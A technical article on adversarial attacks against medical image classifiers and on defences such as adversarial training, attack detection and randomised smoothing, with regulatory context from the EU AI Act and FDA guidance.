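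On PathMNIST, a collection of small images of bowel tissue in nine classes, ResNet-18 classified 90.68% of clean images correctly. Its probabilistic robustness was 77.03% under changes in colour saturation, 66.03% when images were out of focus and only 40.20% under motion blur. ResNet-50 had higher clean accuracy but did about as badly under motion blur, at 40.74%.

Zhang and colleagues argue that probabilistic robustness is a more practical measure than worst-case robustness. Their argument is reasonable for equipment faults if the simulated faults resemble those in the hospital, but a high score is weak evidence that a model can withstand an attacker. The linear X-ray model described earlier would have almost perfect probabilistic robustness to random changes of one grey level, yet an adversarial perturbation of the same size reversed its output.

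A model that is robust to every perturbation in a set is also robust to random draws from that set. But a good worst-case score doesn't guarantee good performance on blurred images, because blur can change pixels by far more than the adversarial budget allows. A hospital concerned about both faults and fraud needs to test on blurred images as well as under worst-case attack.

### What the EU AI Act and the FDA require

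Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Where appropriate, providers must take measures to prevent, detect and respond to inputs designed to make a model err (adversarial examples). High-risk systems include AI-based medical devices that need an independent body's assessment before sale.

These duties don't apply to medical devices yet. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the Act, came into force on 27 July 2026 and moved the start of the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The later date applies to AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices.

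In the United States, the main current document on device security is FDA's *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2026), final guidance issued on 3 February. It contains non-binding recommendations on device design, labelling and the documents that manufacturers submit before sale, including a threat analysis and security testing. It replaced a June 2025 version, and RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, reports that some of the revisions were made to match FDA's new quality-management rules.

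A second document, FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), deals specifically with AI. It was issued as a draft in January 2025, marked "Not for implementation", and was still a draft in mid-July 2026. It lists model evasion, in which someone crafts an input to cause a wrong classification, among the threats manufacturers should consider. FDA has put the final version on the B-list of its planned guidance, below its highest priorities.

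Neither the AI Act nor the two FDA documents set a particular adversarial test, a perturbation budget or a minimum robust accuracy. A manufacturer has to choose and justify these. Two companies could therefore both report that their chest X-ray software withstood adversarial testing, even if one used a single FGSM step with a budget of half a grey level and the other used adaptive attacks with a budget of four grey levels.

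## What does adversarial training require, and what does it gain and cost?

In medical studies, adversarial training has greatly reduced the damage from perturbations no larger than those used in training, usually with a small loss of accuracy on clean images. It gives much less protection against larger perturbations or other kinds of change, and it multiplies the computation needed for training. Some published gains were measured with weak attacks, so the true gains may be smaller.

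### The min-max objective

Ordinary training looks for weights that make the average loss on the training images small. Mądry and colleagues gave adversarial training its standard form, which looks for weights θ that keep the loss small even after the worst perturbation within the budget:

minimise over θ: the average over training images of [ maximum over δ of loss(h(x + δ), y) ], with |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel i

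The maximum inside the brackets is the attacker's problem, and the minimum outside is the developer's. Developers usually approximate the inner maximum with PGD.

Suppose a developer trains the pneumothorax classifier with a budget of one grey level and K = 7 attack steps. For each batch of, say, 32 X-rays, the training program does the following:

1. It shifts every pixel by a random amount within the budget.
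2. It holds the weights fixed and takes seven PGD steps on each X-ray, computing the input gradient afresh each time.
3. It runs the network on the 32 altered X-rays with their original labels, and computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights.
4. It adjusts the weights slightly to lower that loss, discards the altered X-rays and moves on to the next batch.

In step 3 the program treats each altered image as fixed, although a change in the weights would also change the worst perturbation. Danskin's theorem justifies this when the loss is smooth enough, because the gradient of the worst-case loss then equals the ordinary gradient at the worst-case image. Networks with ReLUs aren't perfectly smooth and PGD finds only an approximate worst case, so the theorem supports the method but doesn't guarantee that the computed gradient is exact.

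The altered X-rays have to be regenerated as the network's weights change, because they exploit the weaknesses of one particular set of weights. Balli, Stendardo and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness of a U-Net-based model observer for CT protocol optimization*, tried an alternative that takes less computation. They repeatedly retrained a CT model on adversarial examples built in advance against its previous version, but its robustness did not improve. Hirano and colleagues retrained classifiers of skin images, retinal scans and chest X-rays on images carrying universal perturbations, but this made the networks more robust to such perturbations in very few cases. One possible reason is that a network can learn to ignore the patterns it has seen and still be vulnerable to new ones.

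### Why clean accuracy tends to fall

A linear model shows why adversarial training makes a classifier give up weakly informative pixels. If the model's score is a weighted sum of pixel values, the worst perturbation lowers the score of the correct class by exactly ε times the sum of the absolute weights. The attacker can therefore take away a fixed amount through each pixel the model uses, and using a pixel helps only if it contributes more than that amount.

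In the earlier invented example, a faint pattern shifts each pixel by 0.5 of a grey level in sick patients and by the opposite amount in healthy ones. If an attacker can change each pixel by up to one level, a weight w on such a pixel contributes 0.5|w| to the correct answer, but the attack can subtract |w|, so the best weight is zero. A mass 60 levels brighter than its surroundings contributes 60|w|, and the attack can still subtract only |w|, so the model keeps using it.

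The faint pattern identified sick patients almost perfectly on clean images, but the adversarially trained model cannot rely on it. This is consistent with Mouton and colleagues' results, in which adversarially trained networks were less accurate on clean images.

### The cost in computation

Each attack step takes one gradient computation and the weight update takes one more, so training with K steps takes about K + 1 times as much computation as ordinary training, or about eight times as much for seven steps. Li and colleagues put the usual range at 2 to 10 times, which corresponds to one to nine steps.

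Mixing in clean images changes how much computation training needs. With K attack steps, altering only half of each batch takes K/2 + 1 times the computation of ordinary training, or 4.5 times for seven steps. Training on both a clean and an altered copy of every image takes K + 2 times as much as ordinary training.

Making 100 passes over 8,000 X-rays takes 800,000 gradient computations in ordinary training and 6.4 million with seven attack steps on every image. This much computation is practical for many medical collections, and the developer only has to do it once. In the hospital, the finished network runs as fast as one trained in the usual way.

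Attacks much stronger than PGD are too slow to use on every training batch. When Dong and colleagues timed attacks on retinal photographs, PGD took 22.6 seconds and AutoAttack took 738.6. Developers therefore train with PGD and keep AutoAttack for testing.

### Single-step training and catastrophic overfitting

Training with FGSM needs only one attack step and only doubles the computation, but it can produce a network that resists FGSM and fails against PGD. In the two-pixel example, FGSM moved to (1, 1), where the loss was only 0.2, while a loss of 1.8 was possible at (1, −1). Training on the first point need not lower the loss at the second.

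FGSM training can itself cause gradient masking. It can favor weights for which the loss bends sharply near each image, so that FGSM's single step lands on a harmless point. This lowers the training loss without making the network robust.

Vivek and Babu's FGSM-trained CIFAR-10 network developed such a bend. During training, they also compared the network's raw class scores for FGSM images with those for images from an iterative attack. The scores stayed close for roughly the first 8,000 weight updates and then moved apart. In a network trained with PGD, the scores stayed close until the end of training.

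Researchers call an abrupt failure of this kind catastrophic overfitting. Accuracy under PGD can collapse towards zero within a short stretch of training while accuracy under FGSM stays high or rises. A developer who monitors only FGSM would miss the collapse, so it helps to run PGD on held-out images throughout training. A check that needs less computation is to lengthen the FGSM step and see whether the loss keeps rising, as it did in Vivek and Babu's PGD-trained network.

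Several methods try to keep the speed of single-step training while avoiding the failure. Vivek and Babu penalize differences between the raw scores for FGSM and iterative images, and report robustness comparable to that of multi-step training. Ensemble adversarial training generates some of its FGSM images using a fixed set of other networks. It helps against black-box attacks, but white-box iterative attacks still succeed.

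### How TRADES and MART change the loss

PGD training scores the network only on the altered image. TRADES instead adds two terms, one for accuracy on the clean image and one for stability under attack:

TRADES loss = loss(h(x), y) + β · KL(h(x) ‖ h(x′))

Here x′ is the altered image. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how much two sets of probabilities differ, and is zero when they are identical. The attack in TRADES searches for the x′ that maximises this divergence, so it doesn't use the correct label. A larger β puts more weight on stability and less on clean accuracy.

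Suppose the classifier gives a pneumothorax patient's X-ray a probability of 82% before an attack and 39% after it. The loss in PGD training would be −ln 0.39, or 0.94. In TRADES, the clean loss is 0.20 and the divergence between the two predictions is 0.39. With β = 6, the total is about 2.5, most of which comes from the change in the prediction under attack.

MART, short for misclassification-aware adversarial training, uses the altered image for its main loss and gives extra attention to images that the network finds difficult before any attack:

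MART loss = BCE(h(x′), y) + λ · KL(h(x) ‖ h(x′)) · (1 − p)

In this formula, p is the probability of the correct class on the clean image. BCE is boosted cross-entropy, the ordinary cross-entropy plus a penalty for giving a high probability to the most likely wrong class. For the X-ray above, the divergence has a weight of 1 − 0.82 = 0.18. If the network had given the correct diagnosis a probability of only 30% before the attack, the weight would be 0.70.

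MART had the lowest clean accuracy of the five adversarial training methods in every classification comparison by Dong and colleagues, possibly because it has no separate loss term for clean accuracy.

### CT, mammography and brain MRI

After finding that VGG16 networks were easier to fool on medical images than on photographs, the researchers tried to defend the medical networks. Each network had to recognise cancer, and the two classes were the same size, so guessing would score 50%. The researchers left half the images in each training batch clean and altered the other half with multi-step PGD. They then tested the networks with FGSM, BIM and PGD at a range of budgets.

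| Images | Number of lesions | Clean accuracy before training | Lowest accuracy under attack before training | Largest gain from training, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lung CT | 2,600 | 75.4% | 25.6% | 42.9 |
| Mammograms | 1,696 | 76.4% | 23.5% | 35.7 |
| Brain MRI | 4,000 | 93.6% | 6.3% | 73.2 |

The gains are large partly because the undefended networks did so badly. If the gains were largest where those networks did worst, the defended networks correctly classified about 68% of CT images, 59% of mammograms and 79% of MRI images at that budget. For mammograms, that would be only nine percentage points better than guessing. The researchers call the results far from satisfactory.

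All three test attacks follow the input gradient, so the tests can't rule out gradient masking. Training with several PGD steps makes masking less likely than training with FGSM does.

A very small perturbation budget in training limited the gain in robustness, while a large one stopped the networks from learning, so they did poorly on both clean and altered images. Even a well-trained network gained less as the test budget grew.

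The min-max objective may explain the failure to learn. A network that gives every patient a 50% probability of cancer has a loss of 0.69, and no perturbation can raise it because the network ignores the image. If the perturbation budget is so large that any useful classifier has a worst-case loss above 0.69, the constant 50% prediction is a better solution to the objective.

The same team also used PGD, without retraining, to find the test images whose predictions were easiest to flip. Excluding the most easily flipped fifth raised clean accuracy by 5.9 percentage points for CT, 3.7 for mammograms and 5.2 for MRI.

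These figures imply that the set-aside fifth contained about 85% of the network's errors for MRI, and between a third and two-fifths for the other two tasks. A hospital could send such images to a radiologist, because the method compares the network's answers with one another and doesn't need the true diagnosis. But in a two-class network, the easily flipped images are often those with a predicted probability near 50%. The researchers report no comparison with setting aside the least confident answers, which takes less computation.

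### Pathology slides

Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues trained their kidney and stomach cancer networks on slides altered by PGD with ε = 0.0015, the largest of their three small budgets. The table gives the ResNets' AUC.

| Test budget ε | Kidney, ordinary training | Kidney, adversarial training | Stomach, ordinary training | Stomach, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.960 | 0.954 | 0.782 | 0.754 |
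| 0.00025 | 0.919 | 0.951 | 0.380 | 0.731 |
| 0.00075 | 0.749 | 0.944 | 0.029 | 0.679 |
| 0.0015 | 0.429 | 0.932 | 0.000 | 0.595 |

On kidney slides, adversarial training took almost nothing away from the network's performance on clean slides and preserved nearly all of it under attack. The stomach network lost more on clean slides and, under the strongest of these attacks, ranked only about 60% of pairs correctly. It was also the weaker network to begin with, and a classifier that relies on uncertain evidence has less left to use when an attacker removes part of it.

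The kidney result also holds under a stronger test, AutoAttack. On single tiles at ε = 0.0015, adversarial training cut AutoAttack's success rate against the ResNet from 48.67% to 6.89%, and PGD's from 50.22% to 6.67%. The two attacks' success rates are so close that PGD probably missed few adversarial examples.

Adversarial training protected BiT, the larger CNN in the same study, less against AutoAttack than against PGD. It reduced PGD's success rate from 45.56% to 20.44%, but AutoAttack's only from 56.89% to 41.56%. A test with PGD alone would have missed about half of the successful attacks on the trained network.

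The protection also failed once perturbations grew far enough beyond the limit used in training. At ε = 0.1, PGD fooled the adversarially trained ResNet on 72.44% of tiles, compared with 64.00% for the ordinary one. Training also didn't help the ResNet against AdvDrop, which removes fine detail from an image instead of adding a pattern to it. AdvDrop's success rate hardly changed at its first setting (68.67% before training and 68.89% after) and rose from 55.78% to 75.78% at its last.

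On kidney slides, adversarial training raised the vision transformer's AUC at the two larger attack budgets, but lowered it from 0.944 to 0.932 at the smallest budget and from 0.958 to 0.938 on clean images. The trained transformer was less robust than the trained ResNet on kidney slides but more robust on stomach slides, where its AUC was 0.657 at ε = 0.0015.

### Dual batch normalisation

Many networks contain batch-normalisation layers, which rescale internal signals by subtracting their mean and dividing by their spread. Adversarial images shift both statistics. If clean and adversarial images pass through the same layer, its statistics fit neither group well, which could contribute to the loss of accuracy on clean images.

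In 2021, Han and colleagues proposed training medical networks with dual batch normalisation, which keeps one set of statistics for clean images and another for adversarial ones. Both groups share the network's other weights. Dong and colleagues say the method improves robustness without reducing accuracy on clean images.

Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues, including Han, tried Han's method on kidney slides and found that it did no better than ordinary adversarial training. Its clean AUC was 0.946, compared with 0.954 for ordinary adversarial training, and it was no more resistant to PGD. The difference in clean AUC is small compared with the standard deviation of 0.028 across their repeated runs.

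Even if the method helps on other images, the hospital's software still has to choose one set of statistics before it knows whether anyone has altered the image. If it always uses the clean set, a robustness test must use that set for attacked images too, because a good result with the adversarial set would not describe the system in use.

### Comparing the training methods

Dong and colleagues compared PGD training, TRADES and MART with MPAdvT (multi-perturbations adversarial training) and HAT (helper-based adversarial training). Xu and colleagues designed MPAdvT for diagnostic models, while HAT adds training examples intended to preserve clean accuracy. The tasks were grading diabetic retinopathy into four classes and sorting skin images into three. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255.

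| Training | Retina, ResNet-18 | Retina, Wide-ResNet | Skin, ResNet-18 | Skin, Wide-ResNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 50.0% / 0.0% | 63.7% / 0.0% | 60.0% / 0.1% | 69.6% / 0.0% |
| PGD | 46.7% / 28.3% | 57.9% / 41.5% | 52.0% / 20.9% | 62.4% / 31.8% |
| TRADES | 44.6% / 12.5% | 58.5% / 42.8% | 52.9% / 12.7% | 63.1% / 32.3% |
| MART | 42.5% / 36.7% | 56.6% / 40.3% | 49.6% / 14.0% | 61.8% / 33.8% |
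| MPAdvT | 47.3% / 29.8% | 59.2% / 43.7% | 52.8% / 22.5% | 63.7% / 34.0% |
| HAT | 46.7% / 1.7% | 61.2% / 43.9% | 57.1% / 12.5% | 65.2% / 34.7% |

No method was consistently best. On retinal images, HAT was almost useless with the ResNet-18 but the best of the five with the much larger Wide-ResNet, where all five methods came within four percentage points of one another. The retinal collection has 1,200 photographs, 960 of them used for training, so a gap of that size could easily be due to chance.

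Which training method did better also depended on the size of the perturbation. Against a perturbation of 1/255 on skin images, the ResNet-18 trained with HAT kept 50.7% accuracy and the one trained with PGD kept 47.9%. At 8/255, the PGD-trained network was much more accurate.

The choice of network mattered at least as much as the choice of method. With PGD training, the Wide-ResNet reached 41.5% robust accuracy on retinal images, but MobileNetV2, a small network for devices with little computing power, reached only 24.2%. The larger network was also much more accurate before any attack, so its size may have helped with the task as well as with robustness.

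Li and colleagues tried to reduce the loss of clean accuracy by giving each image its own budget. For each batch, their method measures how much an attack raises the loss on every image. It shrinks the budget for relatively fragile images, whose loss rises more than the batch average, and enlarges it for the more stable ones.

On HAM10000, a collection of skin photographs, ordinary seven-step PGD training lowered clean accuracy from 75.81% to 70.41% and raised accuracy under 50 steps of PGD from 11.60% to 63.14%, averaged over three standard CNNs. Training with individual budgets gave 71.93% clean accuracy and 65.46% under the same attack.

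Twenty steps of BIM reduced the accuracy of the PGD-trained networks to 53.95%, so PGD had overstated their robustness if the two attacks had the same budget. Increasing PGD from 20 to 50 steps did not reveal this, because accuracy stayed the same. Individual budgets barely changed accuracy under BIM (54.00%), but they raised it from 49.18% to 54.84% for three lightweight networks.

### A CT study and a multimodal study from 2026

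Balli and colleagues reported one of the most favourable results. Their network rates how visible a small, faint object is in a CT image and locates it, which helps hospitals choose a suitable radiation dose. The study's 30,000 images show a plastic test object, not patients. After adversarial training, the success rate of a Carlini-Wagner attack on the visibility rating fell from 52% to 7%, with no significant loss of performance on the task.

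The test attacks give reason to doubt this. The Carlini-Wagner attack searches for the smallest harmful perturbation and has no fixed budget, so it should eventually succeed on nearly every image. Before any defence, it succeeded on only about half, while single-step FGSM succeeded on 75%. After training, FGSM still reached about 60% at ε = 0.1, but the Carlini-Wagner attack stayed at 7%. An attack with no limit on perturbation size should not miss so many harmful perturbations that a simpler attack can find.

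The researchers converted the network's single confidence value into four artificial class scores. This is a likely source of trouble, because the attack may have had difficulty following gradients through the conversion. Their FGSM results are more informative. Adversarial training almost eliminated successful FGSM attacks at budgets up to about 0.01. A PGD test at the same budgets would show whether that protection is real or results from a distorted loss surface that misleads FGSM.

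Dhar, Zaidi and Haghighat (2026), in *Effective and Robust Multimodal Medical Image Analysis*, combined adversarial training with randomness. Their network, Robust-MAIL, learns from several kinds of medical image at once and randomly redraws some of its filters and internal noise each time it runs. Under a PGD attack with a budget of 4/255, its accuracy was 65.6% on HAM10000 and 45.7% on PathMNIST, higher than that of six other defences.

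This PGD attack used steps of 10/255. Each pixel can change by only −4 to +4 grey levels, so every ten-level step moves it to one end of that range and never to a value in between. The attack also computed its gradients with one draw of the random noise, while the test used another. An adaptive attack would average the gradients over many draws, and smaller steps would let it refine the result.

Dhar and colleagues also ran AutoAttack, but they built the perturbations on a separate ResNet-101 and transferred them to Robust-MAIL. Its accuracy on HAM10000 was then 78.6%, 13 points higher than under PGD. This tests robustness to an attacker without access to the model, so it can't confirm the white-box result.

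Dual batch normalisation came last under PGD on all six collections in this comparison. However, most of the other methods add randomness, and a test that doesn't average over the random draws makes them look more robust than they are. The ranking is therefore weak evidence about dual batch normalisation.

### What a developer has to decide

The training budget should depend on how an attacker is likely to alter the image. The budget of 0.0015 used on the pathology slides is probably less than half a grey level, and it could protect against someone who alters the values just before the network reads them. Someone who submits 8-bit files would have to change a pixel by at least one whole level, and the transferred attacks that worked best used up to 20 levels. A developer who is worried about such files needs a larger training budget and should expect to lose more accuracy on clean images.

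Training with a larger perturbation budget doesn't always improve robustness by much. Dong and colleagues compared budgets of 4/255 and 8/255 on chest X-rays with 14 possible diseases.

| PGD test budget | AUC, ordinary training | AUC, trained at 4/255 | AUC, trained at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.710 | 0.736 | 0.714 |
| 1/255 | 0.233 | 0.659 | 0.671 |
| 2/255 | 0.157 | 0.602 | 0.626 |
| 4/255 | 0.140 | 0.517 | 0.531 |
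| 8/255 | 0.117 | 0.304 | 0.355 |

Training at 4/255 gave a better clean AUC than either alternative, with almost the same robustness. Dong and colleagues suggest that small perturbations act as extra training data for images that all look much alike. The ordinary network learned from only 8,000 X-rays and had a modest AUC, so a network with more data might not benefit in this way. Neither defended network did much better than guessing against attacks at 4/255, so the training budget is a poor guide to the attack a model can withstand.

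Seven to ten PGD steps are a common starting point for training. If an attack with many more steps or restarts sharply lowers the finished model's robust accuracy, the training attack was too weak. The published comparisons don't show that one training loss is best everywhere, so it makes sense to start with PGD training and try TRADES if clean accuracy drops too much, since its β parameter directly controls the balance between clean and robust accuracy.

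Adversarial training requires more care with class balance than ordinary training does. If 6% of patients have a pneumothorax, a network can ignore the image, give everyone a 6% probability, and have a loss of only 0.23. With equal classes, the lowest loss it can reach without using the image is 0.69. Training on the unbalanced data is therefore much more likely to produce a network that ignores the image, and that network scores 94% robust accuracy under any attack. The VGG16 study and Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues both trained on equal numbers from each class. A developer who does this must still set the decision threshold using a group of patients with realistic class proportions.

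Published accuracies can hide the same problem. About two-thirds of the images in HAM10000 show ordinary moles, so a program that always answered "mole" would be right about 67% of the time, with or without an attack. If the test images have the same mix, the robust accuracies of 65.46% and 65.6% on that collection are slightly lower than that program's. On the two-class version of the retinal task, Dong and colleagues' MART network was 55.0% accurate on clean images and 49.2% under AutoAttack at 8/255. It may be robust, or it may give nearly everyone the same answer, and its sensitivity and specificity would show which.

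The developer also has to decide how many extra missed diagnoses to accept in exchange for robustness. Suppose adversarial training lowers sensitivity on clean X-rays from 85% to 80% and raises it under attack from 10% to 60%, with specificity unchanged. The hospital then misses five more of every 100 sick patients with unaltered images and 50 fewer of every 100 with attacked images. The defence prevents more missed diagnoses than it causes only if attackers alter the images of more than one in 11 sick patients. If attacks are much rarer, a small loss of clean sensitivity can outweigh a large gain in robustness, unless the defended model also handles ordinary faults such as blur better.

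Robustness measured at one hospital may not hold at another. Dong and colleagues adversarially trained a vision-language model on MIMIC, a collection of chest X-rays with written reports, and tested it on three other collections without further training. Under 20 steps of PGD, the model trained with the best of three methods had an AUC of 0.694 on CheXpert, 0.541 on ChestX-ray14 and 0.505 on PadChest. They conclude that the robustness generalises effectively, which fairly describes the CheXpert result. But an AUC of 0.505 means the model could no longer separate sick patients from healthy ones on PadChest. A hospital that adopts a defended model should repeat the clean test and the attacks on its own images, at the threshold it intends to use.

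## Can attacks be detected or removed without retraining the model?

A hospital that buys a finished diagnostic model usually can't retrain it, but it can add software that looks for signs of an attack, or that tries to cancel the perturbation by cleaning the image or running the model on many noisy copies. These methods often work against attackers who don't know about them but are much weaker against those who do. A hospital can also digitally sign its image files, which exposes any later change but doesn't protect against changes made before signing.

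### Unusual activity inside the network

Ma and colleagues tried to recognise adversarial images by the activations they produce, which are the numbers that pass between a network's layers. They took the retinal photographs, X-rays and skin images that their ResNet-50 models had classified correctly, made adversarial copies, and trained a second program to tell the copies from the originals. They tried four versions:

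- A random forest, which combines many decision trees, uses the activations of the network's second-to-last layer directly.
- A support vector machine, another standard classifier, uses rounded versions of the same activations.
- The kernel density method measures how close an image's activations lie to those of training images from the same class. It averages exp(−d² ÷ b²) over those training images, where d is the distance to each one and b sets how quickly the value falls with distance. An image unlike all of them scores close to zero.
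- Local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) uses the distances from an image to its n nearest neighbours, r₁ to rₙ, and computes −1 ÷ (average of ln(rᵢ ÷ rₙ)). Distances of 1, 2 and 4 give 1.4, while distances of 3, 3.5 and 4 give 7.1, so a high value means that the neighbours all lie about equally far away.

The table gives each detector's lowest AUC against FGSM, BIM, PGD and the Carlini-Wagner attack. The AUC is the chance that the detector scores a random adversarial image above a random clean one.

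| Detector | Retina | Chest X-ray | Skin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest on activations | 0.9997 | 0.9997 | 0.9865 |
| Support vector machine on rounded activations | 0.9887 | 0.8763 | 0.8653 |
| Kernel density | 1.0000 | 0.9929 | 1.0000 |
| LID | 0.9420 | 0.7840 | 0.6483 |

Wherever the lowest figure is below 1, it comes from FGSM. Iterative attacks caused more wrong diagnoses but were easier to detect, probably because their extra steps keep raising the loss after the diagnosis has changed and push the activations further from normal.

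Ma and colleagues report that similar detectors often score below 0.80 on everyday photographs. They argue that a photograph activates a large part of a deep layer, so a small distortion there looks like ordinary variation, whereas a medical image activates a small, simple region, and a distortion outside it stands out. They also mapped which parts of the image most influenced the answer. The attack shifted the most influential area from the ear to the face in a photograph of a cat, but from the lesion to areas irrelevant to the diagnosis in medical images.

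Ma and colleagues also report that detectors trained on FGSM or PGD images recognised the other attacks with a perfect AUC of 1. But they trained and tested these detectors on altered copies of the same original images. The result shows that the attacks resemble one another, but it is weaker evidence of how the detectors would perform on new patients.

An attacker who knows about such a detector can include it in the attack. Instead of maximising only the loss, the attacker maximises

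loss(h(x + δ), y) − λ · (distance from the activations of x + δ to normal activations of the wrong class)

where λ sets how much weight the disguise gets. Ma and colleagues foresaw this, and suggested that perturbing the diseased region itself might produce activations that look normal. In 2021 Yao and colleagues published an attack of this general kind, the hierarchical feature constraint. Ashraf, Siddiqi and Farooq (2024), in *Auto encoder-based defense mechanism against popular adversarial attacks in deep learning*, report that it evaded detection effectively on X-rays and retinal photographs, against both ResNet-50 and VGG16. The high AUCs therefore apply to attackers who make no attempt to hide.

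### Small perturbations are harder to find

Joel and colleagues trained five detectors to distinguish clean lung CT scans, mammograms and brain MRI scans from copies perturbed with BIM. They tested each detector on equal numbers of clean and altered images, so guessing would score 50%. Against PGD with ε = 0.004, the best detector, a ResNet, was 100% accurate on CT and mammograms and 90.0% accurate on MRI. A random forest was only 67.1% accurate on mammograms.

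Every detector did better as the perturbation grew. On MRI scans, for instance, a DenseNet detector's accuracy rose from 80.5% to 93.5% when the maximum perturbation size doubled from 0.004 to 0.008. Training a detector on smaller perturbations helped it find small ones, until they became too slight for it to learn.

Very small perturbations do less damage to the diagnosis, as Joel and colleagues point out, but some that are small enough to cause detector errors still cause misdiagnoses. At ε = 0.004, the DenseNet detector misjudged about one MRI scan in five, while PGD made the diagnostic model wrong on more than nine in ten.

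They also compared detection with adversarial training, using equal numbers of clean and BIM-perturbed images.

| Images | No defence | Detection | Adversarial training | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lung CT | 50.58% | 75.63% | 75.76% | 77.59% |
| Mammograms | 50.18% | 76.43% | 66.61% | 70.36% |
| Brain MRI | 50.00% | 74.07% | 87.88% | 79.99% |

These accuracies aren't directly comparable across columns, because Joel and colleagues left out any altered image that the detector caught, whereas the adversarially trained model had to classify every image. On mammograms the detector caught every attack, so the 76.43% is the model's usual accuracy on clean images, and the altered half of the mammograms received no diagnosis from the model. Detection is therefore useful only if someone is available to read the images the detector rejects.

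### Adding noise to expose an attack

Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska (2026), in *Robust Detection of Directional Adversarial Attacks in Deep Neural Networks*, built a detector that needs no training. It adds random noise to the image eight times and takes the median change in the model's predicted probability. A perturbation depends on a precise pattern of pixel changes, so noise can disrupt it and return the prediction to the correct class, while a clean image's prediction should hardly move. The detector flags an image if the change exceeds

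θ = 2 × standard deviation of the changes seen on clean images

Noise with a standard deviation of 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 8 grey levels, was the most generally useful. The FGSM, BIM and PGD attacks had strengths of up to 0.01, or about 2.5 levels. On average, the method detected 94.8% of attacked images and wrongly flagged 3.0% of clean ones. These averages include those three attacks and DeepFool, which looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the model's answer. They cover children's chest X-rays, retinal photographs and brain MRI scans, with two CNNs and a vision transformer for each.

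These attacks were unusually easy to undo because each one stopped as soon as the diagnosis changed, which left the image just across the boundary between healthy and sick. Suppose an attack lowers a sick patient's predicted probability of disease to 45% and stops. If noise then raises the model's score (logit) for disease by 2, the probability rises to 86%, a change of 41 percentage points. If the attack instead continues until the probability is 1%, the same noise raises it only to about 7%. A detector that flags changes of more than 10 points would catch the first image but miss the second.

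The main results also exclude failed attacks and images that the model had misclassified before the attack. In a separate test on chest X-rays that included failed attacks, the method detected 93.8% of altered images whose originals the model had classified correctly, but only 86.1% of altered images across the whole test set.

Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska list "the inability to craft an adaptive attack" among the method's strengths, but they report no attempt to craft one. They also argue, more modestly, that evading the detector is as hard as making a perturbation that survives noise. Attackers can already search for such a perturbation by averaging gradients over many noisy copies of an image, as they do against randomised defences. Until someone tests the detector this way, its 94.8% detection rate applies only to attackers who stop early and don't try to evade it.

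### Cleaning the image and taking a vote

A denoising autoencoder is a network meant to remove the perturbation and pass a usable image to the model. One half compresses the image, and the other half rebuilds it. The network learns to rebuild the clean version by training on pairs of altered and clean images.

Ashraf and colleagues tested an autoencoder for cleaning attacked images on children's chest X-rays with pneumonia, using VGG16, VGG19 and a combination of two other networks. PGD lowered VGG16's accuracy by up to 67%, and the autoencoder raised accuracy under PGD by up to 16% on both VGG networks. If these figures are percentage points measured at the same attack strength, the autoencoder recovered about a quarter of VGG16's lost accuracy.

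Partial cleaning can force an attacker to use a larger budget. In the linear X-ray model described earlier, a perturbation of one grey level moved the score gap by 1.97, enough to overcome a lead of 1.5. A filter that removes 80% of every perturbation would reduce that shift to 0.39, too little to change the diagnosis. An attacker with a budget of five levels could restore the full shift. An attacker who knows the autoencoder's weights may not need a larger budget, because PGD can compute gradients through the autoencoder and classifier together and search for changes that survive cleaning. A strong filter can also smooth away a small nodule or a thin fracture line.

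MedRDF, which Ashraf and colleagues describe in their review of earlier work, uses voting instead. It makes noisy copies of the image, runs an existing model on each and reports the most common diagnosis, along with a confidence score called the Robust Metric. In tests on COVID-19 images and DermaMNIST, a collection of small skin images, it made existing models more robust without retraining.

Voting reduces the effect of random variation between noisy copies of an X-ray, but it doesn't correct a shift in the model's predictions across all of them. Suppose a two-class model is right on 70% of the copies. A vote of 101 copies will then almost always be right. If a perturbation lowers that share to 40%, the vote will be wrong about 98% of the time. The protection depends on how far an attacker can lower the share, which you can't tell from a voting result alone.

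### Randomised smoothing and its guarantee

Randomised smoothing uses a similar vote, but adds a mathematical limit on how far a perturbation can move the share. The system adds normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel and returns the class that the model would choose most often over all such noise. Write p_A for the probability of that class and p_B for the probability of the runner-up. No perturbation shorter than the certified radius R can change the system's answer, where

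R = (σ ÷ 2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

The function Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. With two classes, p_B is 1 − p_A and the formula becomes R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p_A).

The two-class formula can be explained geometrically. If the model's boundary between diagnoses is a flat surface and 99% of noisy copies fall on the correct side, the image must lie 2.33 standard deviations of the noise from the boundary. A perturbation must move the image that whole distance before half the copies fall on the wrong side. Boundaries can also be curved, but among all models that classify 99% of the copies correctly, one with a flat boundary loses its correct majority under the smallest perturbation. The guarantee therefore holds regardless of the network's internal structure or the strength of the attack.

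If σ = 0.25 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1 and the classifier finds a pneumothorax in 99% of noisy copies, the certified radius is 0.25 × 2.33, or 0.58.

That radius limits the L2 norm (the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes), whereas ε limits each pixel separately. If an attacker changes only one pixel of an X-ray, the guarantee covers a change of up to 0.58 of the brightness range, or 148 grey levels. If the attacker changes all 50,176 pixels equally, it covers only 0.0026 per pixel, about two-thirds of a grey level, because the L2 norm is then 224 times the change per pixel. A pattern that changes every pixel by 20 levels, the budget of the pathology attack on foundation models, has an L2 norm of 17.6 on an image of this size, which is 30 times the certified radius.

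A guarantee against a change of one grey level in every pixel needs a radius of 0.88. With the same noise, the model would have to give the correct answer on about 99.98% of noisy copies. The hospital can only estimate that share by sampling. To establish it with 99.9% confidence, the hospital would need to test about 31,000 noisy copies of a single X-ray and get the same answer on every one.

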